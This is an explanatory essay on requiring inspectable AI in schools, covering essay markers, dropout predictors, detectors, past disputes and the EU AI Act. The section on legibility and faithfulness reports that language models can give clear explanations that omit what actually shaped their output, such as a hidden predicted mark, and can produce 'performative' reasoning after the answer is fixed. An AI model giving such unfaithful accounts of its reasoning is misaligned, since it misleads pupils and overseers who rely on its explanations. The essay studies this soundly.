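# Should schools be required to use AI models whose reasoning can be inspected?

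## What inspecting a school AI system's reasoning would mean

Schools, universities and exam bodies use AI to mark essays, predict which pupils will drop out, place pupils in courses, monitor exams and tutor. Often the system returns a result and little else. If inspectable reasoning were required, schools could use only systems that let people examine how they reach a result. This is a narrower step than banning generative AI from classrooms. How demanding the requirement is depends mostly on what "inspect" means, which could be anything from reading a product manual to redoing a calculation by hand.

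### Who would make the rule, and whom it would bind

A legislature has the longest reach. The EU's AI Act binds companies that supply the European market even if they are based elsewhere (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). Its heaviest duties short of a ban apply to a category of "high-risk" systems. An education ministry can instruct the schools it runs, and sometimes it also makes the software, in which case its rule would apply to its own product. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) reports that Singapore's education ministry conceived Markly, an essay-feedback tool, in 2025.

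Exam regulators work through exam boards. In England, the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual) sets conditions for some 240 awarding organisations, which run exams and award qualifications. Ofqual (2024) confirmed that these organisations may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work, because its rules call for human judgement and because AI marking risks bias, inaccuracy and "a lack of transparency in how marks are awarded". Ofqual updated the paper in July 2026 and described its approach as unchanged, in a notice reprinted by the British Association of Teachers of the Deaf (BATOD) as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Awarding organisations then pass the ban on. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, for example, applies it to the schools and colleges that mark on Gateway's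 behalf.

A school district or purchasing consortium has no such authority. It can decline to buy or write a condition into a contract, but that condition binds only the company that signs.

In an invented example, a school district has 10,000 practice exam essays to mark, each out of 20. It wants to use a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, and a company offers a service that does this. The district uploads the essays and the mark scheme, and the service returns a mark and a short comment for each essay. Teachers will use the marks to choose pupils for revision classes. Real schools are also buying help with marking. No More Marking, a British assessment company, piloted a system for practice English exams with 14 schools in June and July 2026 and filled 50 places for the next round, according to the company's *Double Marker*.

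Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the district is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. One organisation can be both, because the definition of a provider also covers a body that puts a system into service for its own use. If the district hired a contractor to build a marking system and ran it under the district's name, the district would become the provider.

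The distinction matters because the pupil complains to the district, but the company holds the information. Many companies that sell school software build on another developer's language model, and they can hand over only as much of the model's reasoning as that developer releases.

### How three families of system reach an output

The oldest kind of system is the statistical predictor, which estimates, for example, a pupil's risk of dropping out or the right course for them. The simplest predictors need no machine learning. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) gives the example of a warning that goes off when a pupil's grade average falls below a set level. More elaborate ones search past pupils' records for patterns associated with dropping out, then look for those patterns in current pupils. The score in the Kentucky Department of Education's *Targeted Interventions* uses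 attendance, behaviour, grades, test scores, guardian involvement and household data, and its model is based on pupils who previously dropped out of the same school.

The algorithm behind the GRAD Score responds to patterns across inputs, so an absence need not count for the same amount in every pupil's score. *Understanding the GRAD Score*, a presentation by Schaaf and Budijono, two staff of the company that makes the tool, lists the idea of a weighted sum, with set points for absences and for a failed course, as the first "myth" about the score. The Connecticut State Department of Education's *Early Indication Tool* uses random forests, among other methods. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that a computer derives from a different random sample of the data. A person can follow one short tree, but following several hundred is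 much harder, and the school receives only a rating of high, medium or low.

Language models do the marking, the written feedback and much of the newer tutoring. They process text in small pieces and repeatedly compute which piece is likely to come next. There is more than one way to get a mark out of them, and older kinds of automatic marker are still in use. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, lays out five routes from a pupil's answer to a machine-generated mark:

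- A program applies rules that examiners wrote, such as one mark for "oxygen" and none for anything else.
- Developers choose measurable features of the text and fit a model that predicts human marks from them.
- Developers train a neural network on human-marked answers and leave it to form its own features.
- Developers take an existing language model and train it further on human-marked answers.
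- Someone gives a general-purpose language model the mark scheme and the answer, and asks for a mark.

The district's company takes the last route. Its model generates the number 11 as text that is likely to follow the mark scheme, the essay and whatever the model has already written. As a result, the same essay can get a different mark on a second run, and Williamson notes that this happens even with the randomness setting at zero.

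A model can write out its working before giving a mark, which researchers call a chain of thought, but it does not have to. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) compared marking with and without this step. In tutoring, there may be more than text to inspect. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) describes tutoring systems that keep a "learner model", a running record of what the pupil seems to know, and use it to pick the next task. A pupil stuck on easy exercises would want to see that record more than an explanation of a single hint.

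The remaining systems are detectors. Exam-monitoring software compares signals from a camera, a microphone or the pupil's screen with patterns that its developers associate with cheating. Detectors of AI-written text analyse wording, for instance by measuring how predictable each word is from the words before it. Both compute a score and raise a flag if it exceeds a threshold, and the flag amounts to an accusation. Ofqual told awarding organisations in December 2023 that using AI as the only remote invigilator is unlikely to comply with its rules. Its later advice note, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), is similarly cautious about detection tools. According to Digital Watch's summary, *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, these tools can supply evidence but should not settle a case, because they produce both false alarms and misses.

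Only the language models among these systems write anything that looks like reasoning. Schools could not get written reasoning from a random forest or a program that tracks eye movements, even if a rule required it from every AI system they use.

### Four levels of inspectability

Suppose a pupil in the district gets 11 out of 20 and thinks she deserved more. Her options depend on how much of the system she, or someone acting for her, can inspect. There are roughly four possibilities.

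Product documentation is a general account of how the system works, what its developers trained it on and where it fails. Kieser and colleagues say it should cover the training data, the training method, the role of each component and how to read the outputs. The pupil might learn from it that a general-purpose language model applied the exam board's mark scheme and was less accurate on very short essays in trials, but she would learn nothing about her own essay.

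Documentation can still be very useful to the district if it includes the right numbers. Kieser and colleagues describe a hypothetical early-warning system that classifies 93% of 1,000 students correctly. A manual that gave only that figure would be accurate but nearly useless, because the system missed 20 of the 50 students who failed their exam, and 50 of the 80 students it flagged passed.

Stated reasons come with the individual result. Our pupil might read: "Clear opening and well-chosen quotations, but the second argument lacks evidence." A more detailed version would break up the mark. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) studies trait-by-trait scoring of argumentative essays, and with that approach her 11 might consist of 4 out of 5 for organisation, 3 for evidence, 2 for argument and 2 for language. She can then dispute the mark by pointing to the evidence in her second argument and asking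 a teacher to look at it.

A reasoning trace is the full text that the model writes while working out the mark. In hers, the model might propose 13, then take off two marks because a quotation "does not appear in the play". If she finds the line in her copy, she has caught a factual error that the short comment didn't reveal. But a trace may be longer than the essay, and the district would have 10,000 of them.

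Many people who ask for a trace will get a reasoning summary, a shortened version that a model writes and the provider shows in place of the original. The summary of this pupil's trace might well omit the sentence about the quotation, and she would have no way of knowing. For her purposes, the summary is in the same category as stated reasons, even though it describes a trace.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow each step from the input to the decision, a property Kieser and colleagues call "simulatability". Grading an essay this way would mean replacing the language model with something like the following points table, which is invented for illustration.

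| What the program counts | Rule | Her essay | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 point per full 100 words, up to 8 | 640 words | 6 |
| Quotations from the play | 1 point each, up to 6 | 4 quotations | 4 |
| Range of vocabulary | Band from 0 to 6 | Band 3 | 3 |
| Spelling | Minus 1 for each error per 100 words | 2 errors per 100 words | −2 |
| Total | | | 11 |

A student can check every line of the marking and see that the quality of her argument counted for nothing. The example is crude, but designers do face a similar temptation. Williamson points out that designers of feature-based marking systems must decide whether to include features such as length, which have little to do with what the exam is meant to assess but can bring the marks closer to those of human markers. Full inspectability lets people see such a choice, but the choice may still be a bad one.

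Post-hoc explanations do not fit neatly on this scale. A separate method examines an output after the model has produced it, typically by changing the inputs to see how the output changes, or by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the one being explained. Two widely used methods are SHAP and LIME. The result is usually a list of influential inputs, such as "absences in March" and "change of school" for a dropout score. Like stated reasons, the list concerns one pupil, but this approach also works on predictors and detectors that write no text. The underlying model remains as complicated as before, and the list can be wrong about it. For essay marks, Williamson cites a 2024 assessment by Lottridge and colleagues that word-importance scores could not yet explain AI-generated marks satisfactorily.

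The words "transparent", "explainable" and "interpretable" have no settled meanings, so anyone drafting a rule should be wary of them. Kieser and colleagues warn about the confusion, but swapped "explainability" and "interpretability" themselves when reporting other people's definitions and had to add two footnotes after publication. A supplier could satisfy a demand for "explainable AI" with a manual, a comment or a list of influential words.

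### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a person can read and follow the reasoning shown. Faithfulness is how closely that reasoning matches what actually produced the output. The two often go together. In experiments reported in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training a model for faithfulness alone raised its average legibility score by 1.5 points, while training it only for correct answers lowered the score by 2.1. But a reader cannot tell from clarity alone whether an explanation is faithful.

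Suppose the district's upload form attaches each pupil's predicted mark to the essay, and nobody notices. Our pupil's predicted mark is 11. The model returns 11 and comments that the second argument lacks evidence. The comment is specific and clear, and a teacher might agree with it. Then someone removes the prediction and runs the essay ten more times, and the mark is 14 or 15 every time. The prediction had lowered the mark, and the comment never mentioned it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes similar earlier experiments, in which a suggested answer in the prompt changed a model's output without a corresponding change in its written reasoning.

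A full reasoning trace could have the same defect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work on "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps producing steps long after its answer is fixed. Williamson raises the possibility that a system might base a mark on the first half of an essay and disregard the rest, and a sensible-looking comment would not rule this out.

An explanation can also be faithful but too long to help a pupil. Some of the feature-based markers that Williamson describes combine as many as 1,500 measurements of a text. If the formula is simple enough, a specialist can trace exactly how those measurements produced the 11, but the pupil could have to make sense of a spreadsheet with 1,500 rows.

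## What past disputes over school algorithms show about the need

The case for requiring inspection is strongest if school algorithms have already caused harm that inspection would have caught. Seven disputes are documented well enough to check this. In Houston, in France and at a university in New York, people could not find out how an algorithm had reached a result. English exam regulators and Dutch student-finance officials could read their own rules, but the rules still caused harm. In Wisconsin and Nevada, the problem was mostly how accurate a prediction was or how the state used it.

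### Houston's secret teacher scores

In 2011 the Houston Independent School District in Texas began rating teachers partly on "value added", the growth in their pupils' test scores compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated each teacher's value-added score with a system called EVAAS. The system divided the score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands. SAS treated the equations and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district.

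In 2012, the Houston Independent School District made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing teachers' contracts, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It "exited" 20.3% of them in the first year of the scheme, 24.4% in the second and 25.0% in the third. The president of the local union named 12 members whose permanent contracts had ended because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without a formal hearing.

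A teacher who suspected a mistake had no way to prove it. The district admitted that it did not check SAS's figures and that any teacher who tried to recalculate a score would fail. The union's expert, who had far more access to the code than a teacher would get, couldn't reproduce the scores either. The district would not have promptly corrected even a proven mistake. It told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's rating too.

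The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over urine tests. Their samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute. Houston's teachers were in much the same position. They had an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the pupils linked to them. That amounts to product documentation plus a little individual data, and the court thought it was too little for someone about to lose a job. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not base dismissals on them. (EU courts have met the same conflict in rulings on automated decisions.)

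In May 2017 the court refused to throw out the Houston teachers' claim of unfair procedure, and the two sides settled that October, before a final verdict. The AFT, the Houston federation's national union, said that the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, pay $237,000 towards legal costs, and set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisal.

The court did not identify any teacher whose score SAS had miscalculated, but its point was that nobody would have known if there had been one. Access to the calculation would have exposed a coding error or a pupil assigned to the wrong teacher. It would not have settled whether the formula was any good, because a Houston teacher with full access to the code could have found that SAS had calculated an unfair score correctly. Education Week (2017) noted that the approach put some groups at risk of lower scores, including teachers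 of English learners and of high-achieving pupils. The teachers' lawyers argued that such bias, along with the scores' volatility, made the whole system irrational. The court sided with the district on that claim because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

### France's local admission algorithms

French judges gave a different answer to a similar complaint. Applicants for undergraduate places in France use a national platform called Parcoursup. When a course has more applicants than places, a university commission reviews the applications and may use a "local algorithm" to help rank them. French law normally requires public bodies to disclose the rules behind such processing, both online and to the person concerned, but a 2018 law exempted university admissions to protect the secrecy of the commissions' deliberations. Rejected applicants could still ask for the criteria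 and the academic reasons in their own cases, but nobody could ask before a decision, and outsiders could not ask at all.

UNEF, a national students' union, challenged the exemption. Its *L'opacité de la sélection sur Parcoursup devant le Conseil Constitutionnel* (2020) called for the release of the algorithms and blamed Parcoursup for shutting out thousands of students every year.

The Constitutional Council, in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020), upheld most of the exemption. It reasoned that universities did not have to use an algorithm and could never base a decision on one alone. Applicants could read beforehand what a course expected, and rejected applicants could learn how the university had weighted its criteria. The Council also rejected the argument that withholding the algorithms weakened a student's right to go to court. But it found that never informing the public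 went too far. After each year's admissions close, every institution must now publish a report on the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithmic processing. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government promised to help courses produce these reports.

The Council based this duty on the public's right to ask officials for an account of their work. It did not need to count applicants whom a faulty algorithm had ranked wrongly and did not do so, which makes the case weak evidence of harm. The case is more useful as a precedent for a moderate form of disclosure, in which applicants receive the reasons for the decision on their application, the criteria are public, and the code is not disclosed. However, a public report that appears after admissions close comes too late for anyone who has just missed a place, though it can help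 researchers and next year's applicants.

The different outcomes in Houston and France make some sense, because Houston had a company calculate the scores and then treated them as nearly decisive, while French commissions were formally required to look at the applications themselves. The Council's reasoning would be much less convincing if commissions in practice accepted whatever ranking the algorithm produced.

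### An AI-text detector at Adelphi University

In November 2024 a history professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a first-year student, Orion Newby, zero for an essay after running it through Turnitin, whose AI-writing detector returned a score of 100%. The university's violation report contained no details of how Turnitin had arrived at the score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, an article on LongIsland.com. Newby said his only help had come from a tutor in the university's programme for autistic students. He submitted results from two other detectors, which had put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop or be blocked from registering, and refused his appeal.

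Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism consultant, described AI detectors as "black boxes" in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*. He contrasted them with traditional plagiarism checks, whose findings a person can examine. If a checker reports that a student copied a paragraph from a book, someone can check the book, whereas an AI detector's score of 100% gives the student no comparable evidence to rebut.

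Newby sued, and a state judge, Marber (2026), annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* for several reasons. The professor had emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and had encouraged him to contest the result, which in the judge's view undermined the accusation. The office had ignored the two contrary detector results and had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser, a right under the university's code. The officer who issued the finding had also handled the appeal. Marber did not rule on whether the detector was reliable or whether a university may rely on a secret one.

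This case gives only modest support to requiring inspectable AI in schools. If Turnitin had released the full calculation, Newby might have learned which of his sentences the software flagged as too predictable. But people write predictable sentences too, and he would still have needed someone willing to weigh his evidence. An independent appeal could have given him that in December 2024. Instead he waited until January 2026, and Newsday put the legal costs at six figures. The newspaper also reported that the university was evaluating the decision; no report of an appeal has followed. Other students can't count on the same result. Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, a law firm's guide for institutions, discusses the ruling alongside *Yang v. Neprash*, another recent case, in which the court sided with the university.

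### England's 2020 exam grades

When the British government cancelled the summer exams of 2020 because of the pandemic, Ofqual calculated grades in England with a set of formulas rather than machine learning. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the formulas step by step with worked examples.

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils. Ofqual expected the grades to be generous, and they were. At A level, the exams most pupils take at 18, teachers proposed an A or better for 37.7% of entries, compared with 25.2% in the 2019 results. Ofqual therefore gave priority to each school's past results.

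An invented class of eight A-level pupils shows how this worked. Their school entered 24 pupils for the subject over the previous three years, and all of them have results from GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16.

1. The calculation starts with the past pupils. Nine of the 24 got a B or better, which is 37.5%.
2. It then adjusts for differences in GCSE results between the old and new pupils. The formula is P = c + r(q − p). Here c is the past share, p is the share that national patterns would predict for the past pupils from their GCSEs, and q is the same prediction for the current class. The last term, r, reduces the adjustment when GCSE records are missing. No records are missing here, so r is 1. The new class has slightly better GCSEs, so say q is 5 points higher than p, which raises the predicted share to 42.5%.
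3. The size of the class determines how much the teachers' grades count. The formula takes the harmonic mean of the two groups, an average that stays close to the smaller number: 1 ÷ (0.5/8 + 0.5/24) = 12. Below 5, the teachers' grades decide how many pupils get each grade. Above 15, they count for nothing. In between, their weight is (15 − 12) ÷ 10, or 0.3. The teachers proposed a B or better for six of the eight, which is 75%, so the blended share is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 42.5% = 52.25%.
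4. The final share has to become a whole number of pupils. Since 52.25% of eight is 4.18, the four pupils at the top of the teachers' ranking get a B or better.

Applying the same steps at every grade gives this result, ignoring a national adjustment that could move pupils near a boundary. All the figures are illustrative.

| Grade or better | Past pupils | After GCSE adjustment | Teachers' grades | Blended share | Pupils out of 8 |
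|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 15% | 37.5% | 21.75% | 2 |
| B | 37.5% | 42.5% | 75% | 52.25% | 4 |
| C | 75% | 80% | 100% | 86% | 7 |
| D | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 93% | 7 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8 |

The teachers had proposed three As, three Bs and two Cs, but the pupils get two As, two Bs, three Cs and an E. Half the class loses at least one grade. The pupil in eighth place falls from a C to an E because three of the 24 earlier pupils got an E, so the method reserves part of a place for that grade. She could verify every step with the school's data and a calculator, which no one can do with a language model. But unless she found an error in the data, nothing she could say about her own ability would change her grade.

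The published formulas also show which pupils kept their teachers' grades. A school that entered three pupils every year would have a harmonic mean of 4.5, so its teachers' grades would stand. With ten pupils a year, the mean would be 15 and the teachers' grades would not count at all. Small classes are more common in some subjects than in others. According to Ofqual's interim report, 71% of schools and colleges with A-level mathematics entries had purely statistical results, compared with 2% for German. The share of pupils getting an A or better exceeded Ofqual's statistical prediction by 0.4 percentage points in mathematics and by 15.8 points in German.

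Ofqual lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. On 17 August 2020, only days after the results came out, the authorities switched to the teachers' grades, according to the official guidance *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* adds that pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher, and that Ofqual's then chair apologised publicly.

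The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, examined the episode in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* and found that regulators across the UK had published full technical details only on results day. They were short of time, did not want to make students anxious and worried that teachers would submit different grades if they knew the method. The watchdog thought that more outside scrutiny might have built agreement among experts. A statistician who had the formulas in June could have tried them on a class like the one above and found the E. Early disclosure would at least have given someone the chance to object, though Ofqual already knew how its own method worked and went ahead.

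Ofqual had also tested the method's accuracy on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it came within one grade of the real result more than 90% of the time. That result excludes schools with fewer than ten pupils in a subject and assumes that teachers ranked their pupils correctly. The Office for Statistics Regulation accepted the regulators' finding that gaps between social groups had not widened. But before results day, nobody looked in any depth at individual grades, in particular those far below the teacher's prediction. Outcome testing can therefore miss this kind of harm too, if the tester looks only at averages. The regulators expected appeals to deal with these grades, but an appeal panel would have had little evidence to consider, since there were no exam papers to re-mark.

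### The Dutch student-finance agency's risk score

Even a rule much simpler than Ofqual's can have hidden effects. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO, the government agency that pays it, checks whether they have moved out. From 2012 to 2023, DUO chose students for these checks partly with a risk score based on the type of course, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher.

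Officials at the Dutch student finance agency wrote the criteria for selecting students for fraud checks, and anyone at the agency could have read them in a minute. The criteria did not include ethnicity, but in 2023 Dutch journalists reported that students accused of fraud overwhelmingly came from migrant families. A review by the consultancy PwC confirmed that the checks had fallen disproportionately on these students, and the education minister apologised in March 2024. That November the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 people.

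Each criterion has a plausible justification. A student who claims to live two streets from her parents is arguably a better candidate for a check than one who lives across the country. But students from migrant families are more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents, and someone reading the rule would not see the problem without already knowing this. A table of who got checked, broken down by background, would have revealed the pattern within the first year. New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms requires a similar breakdown.

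### Predictions in Wisconsin and Nevada

Wisconsin's education department predicts which middle-school pupils will fail to graduate on time and passes the ratings to their schools. The news site The Markup reported in 2023 that these warnings were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils.

In the same year, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues published an evaluation based on nearly a decade of the state's data. They found that the system was good at sorting pupils by risk, though such a system could still raise many false alarms because most pupils graduate. The researchers estimated that it might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking at pupils' schools and districts,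 without scoring individuals.

Someone had to compare the software's predictions with what happened later to discover that three in four such flags were wrong and that flagged pupils gained little. Inspection would not have revealed either fact, because a teacher could understand exactly why the software had flagged a pupil without knowing how often such flags were wrong or how much flagged pupils gained.

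Nevada had long counted pupils from poor families as "at risk" when distributing extra money to schools. It then based this funding on the GRAD Score, a commercial dropout prediction also used in Kentucky. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the number of at-risk pupils fell from more than 270,000 to fewer than 65,000, and some schools lost money they had relied on. With access to the formula, a head teacher might have been able to forecast the loss or query a pupil's score. But the main dispute was over whether poor children who were likely to graduate still deserved extra funding. That is a political question, and the state could have faced it sooner by running the score for a year before basing any budget on it.

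### What would have helped

The table sorts the seven disputes by the measure that would probably have done most good.

| Dispute | Most useful measure | What it would not have fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Disclosure of the method and data, so that teachers could recalculate scores | A correctly calculated but unfair measure |
| Parcoursup | Reasons for rejected applicants and published criteria | Ranking errors that nobody looked for |
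| Adelphi | An appeal before someone new, who weighs the student's evidence | The detector's errors in other cases |
| England | Outcome testing that includes the worst individual results | The lack of exam papers to judge from |
| DUO | Outcome testing by group | Wrong accusations against individuals |
| Wisconsin | Outcome testing, including whether warnings help | Schools that lack the means to help |
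| Nevada | A trial run before money depended on the score | Disagreement over who deserves the money |

Only the Houston dispute clearly supports inspection of the calculation itself, so a regulator who simply counted disputes would put most of the effort into testing and appeals. That count probably understates the need for inspection, because a dispute reaches a court or a newspaper when somebody notices a problem, and people are less likely to notice errors in a system that nobody can check. If SAS's code had contained a serious bug, the teachers might have lost their jobs without anyone finding out about it. Disclosure can also make testing and appeals possible, since outsiders can't easily test a system if they don't know that it exists or whom it has selected.

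None of the seven disputes concerns a mark given by a language model, and most of the systems predate the use of such models in schools. The French and Texan rulings are still relevant to the hypothetical district with 10,000 essays. A manual is a poor basis for a serious decision about one person, and a human who is formally in charge must be free in practice to disagree with the software.

Houston's remedy is harder to apply to language models. The teachers wanted to repeat a calculation that has one right answer, whereas a language model can give the same work different marks on different runs. The developer may also have withdrawn the version that marked a pupil's work by the time she complains. She could not then rerun the marking, just as the air traffic controllers had no sample left to test.

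Unlike the pupils of 2020, however, she has an essay that a teacher can re-mark in a few minutes without knowing how the model arrived at 11. Re-marking a few hundred others would also show the district whether the model makes the same mistake elsewhere. Nobody can check a dropout prediction this way, because the pupil has not yet dropped out or graduated, and an accusation of AI writing often has no independent check at all. The need to see how the system got its answer is therefore greater for dropout scores and cheating flags than for essay marks, yet only the essay marker writes any reasoning.

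## Checking which school uses EU law covers and what it demands

The EU's AI Act classifies school software by its purpose, not by how hard its output is to check, even though dropout scores and cheating flags are harder to check than essay marks. Most of the Act's duties apply only to purposes on a high-risk list. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people rights over automated decisions about them, whether or not the system is on that list. If the district with 10,000 practice essays were in an EU country, it would have to consider both laws, but neither would require the company to produce a reasoning trace for each mark.

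### The high-risk list and its exceptions

Point 3 of Annex III to the AI Act lists four uses in education and vocational training:

- 3(a): deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
- 3(b): evaluating learning outcomes
- 3(c): assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- 3(d): monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

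The list covers public and private institutions, from early childhood to adult education. Its wording is brief, and the most detailed guide to it is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published on 19 May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but no final version had appeared by the start of December.

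A system can have a listed purpose and still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only a limited job, and the European Commission gives examples for schools. The system may carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications into undergraduate and postgraduate piles. It may improve work a person has already finished, such as an exam paper with an ambiguous question. It may look for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher suddenly marking more harshly, provided that a person reviews what it finds. Or it may help prepare for an assessment, such as by suggesting questions for a teacher to ask. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*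 (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

In education, the exemption often won't apply, because a system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance or behaviour. But profiling alone does not put a system on the list. A dropout predictor profiles every pupil, yet the draft excludes "learning analytics platforms" that track progress and inform teachers. A score like Wisconsin's could therefore fall outside the Act's main duties unless a school used it to place pupils in courses or levels.

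The draft is not always consistent about profiling. In one example, a person supervising an online test suspects a student of cheating, and an AI system compares the student's typing and mouse movements with known cases. The Commission treats this as exempt because it considers the system to be improving a completed human activity. But the comparison looks a lot like profiling, and the supervisor's suspicion hardly seems "completed" if the software is used to confirm it. A school would be unwise to rely on that example to justify buying such a product.

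The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, also lists nine practices that the Act bans outright. One of these bans, in force since February 2025, prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor that monitors pupils' faces for boredom is therefore illegal, however well its reasoning is explained. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns, so it would not cover a tutor that infers frustration from what a pupil writes.

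At the other extreme, some school algorithms are not "AI systems" under the Act. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. This exclusion would probably have covered Ofqual's 2020 grading formulas and the Dutch student-finance agency's risk score, had the Act existed then. The district could probably also leave the Act's scope by replacing its language model with a hand-written points table.

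### Sorting six common products

The table applies the draft guidelines to six products. Not all of them appear in the draft by name, so some answers are inferences from similar examples.

| Product | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Essay marker | High-risk if marks count towards a final grade, otherwise not | Teachers consult practice marks when they decide final grades |
| Homework tutor | Not high-risk | The tutor issues end-of-unit grades that teachers use |
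| Admissions ranker | High-risk | The software only organises files and ranks nobody |
| Exam monitor | High-risk | The software only checks identity |
| AI-text detector | Not high-risk for submitted homework | An institution runs it live during a supervised test |
| Lesson planner | Not high-risk | The planner assigns pupils to courses or levels |

The essay marker is the hardest to classify. The Commission separates summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a pupil improve, and treats only the first as high-risk. The district's practice marks don't affect grades, so its marker would not be on the high-risk list. Choosing pupils for revision classes probably doesn't change that, since a few extra lessons are hardly a different course or level of education.

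However, the district should not rely too heavily on this. Annex III itself covers evaluating learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are "used to steer the learning process". The draft omits those words when it introduces the category, and even lists recommending remedial modules as a purpose of evaluation before restricting the category to summative assessment. A list of pupils who need revision classes steers their learning in the ordinary sense, so a court could decide that the Act covers it. The same argument would apply to many homework tutors.

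The provider's stated purpose also matters. Suppose the company sells the marker for practice only, and the district later uses it for final grades. Because the district changed the purpose, it becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The company would normally have to help by supplying documentation, information about known failures and technical access. But it owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so cautious suppliers will presumably say this in every contract. The exemption is in Article 25 as amended in 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces.

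A homework tutor is easier to classify, at least under the draft, because it gives feedback and adjusts exercises without deciding anything about the pupil's future. Its provider must still make sure pupils know they are dealing with AI. This duty, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026, but it doesn't cover how the tutor works.

A system that ranks applicants for admission is high-risk even if officials make the final decision, because its ranking can influence them. A website that suggests courses to school-leavers based on their interests is not on the high-risk list, because the school-leavers make the choice.

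Exam monitors and AI-text detectors both produce accusations, but the draft treats them very differently, for reasons that have little to do with what the accused student stands to lose. Point 3(d) covers only monitoring during tests. The Commission says it does not cover checking homework or essays for plagiarism, because students did the work unsupervised and the check comes afterwards. The Commission does not mention detectors of AI-written text, but the same reasoning fits them. An EU student in Orion Newby's position at Adelphi would therefore have no rights under the high-risk rules, while a student whom a camera flagged for looking away from the screen during a test would.

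### What the high-risk duties let people see

If the district uses the marks for final grades, its marker is high-risk, and six sets of duties affect how much people can find out about it.

| Article | Who gets the information | Level of inspectability |
|---|---|---|
| 11, technical documentation | Authorities | Product documentation |
| 13, transparency | The district | Product documentation, plus stated reasons if the system can give them |
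| 14, human oversight | Staff who supervise the system | Stated reasons or post-hoc explanations, where available |
| 26, deployers' duties and logs | The district, and authorities on request | None guaranteed, although a log could include a trace |
| 27, fundamental-rights assessment | The supervising authority | None, because it concerns the use of the system |
| 86, explanation of a decision | The pupil | Stated reasons |

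The technical documentation required by Article 11 is more detailed than a user manual. It must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, the training data and the test results, including accuracy for particular groups. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. But the company writes the documentation for regulators, and the district has no right to a copy. For education systems, the company assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the product goes on sale. If the company developed the underlying language model itself, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it; otherwise, a national authority would.

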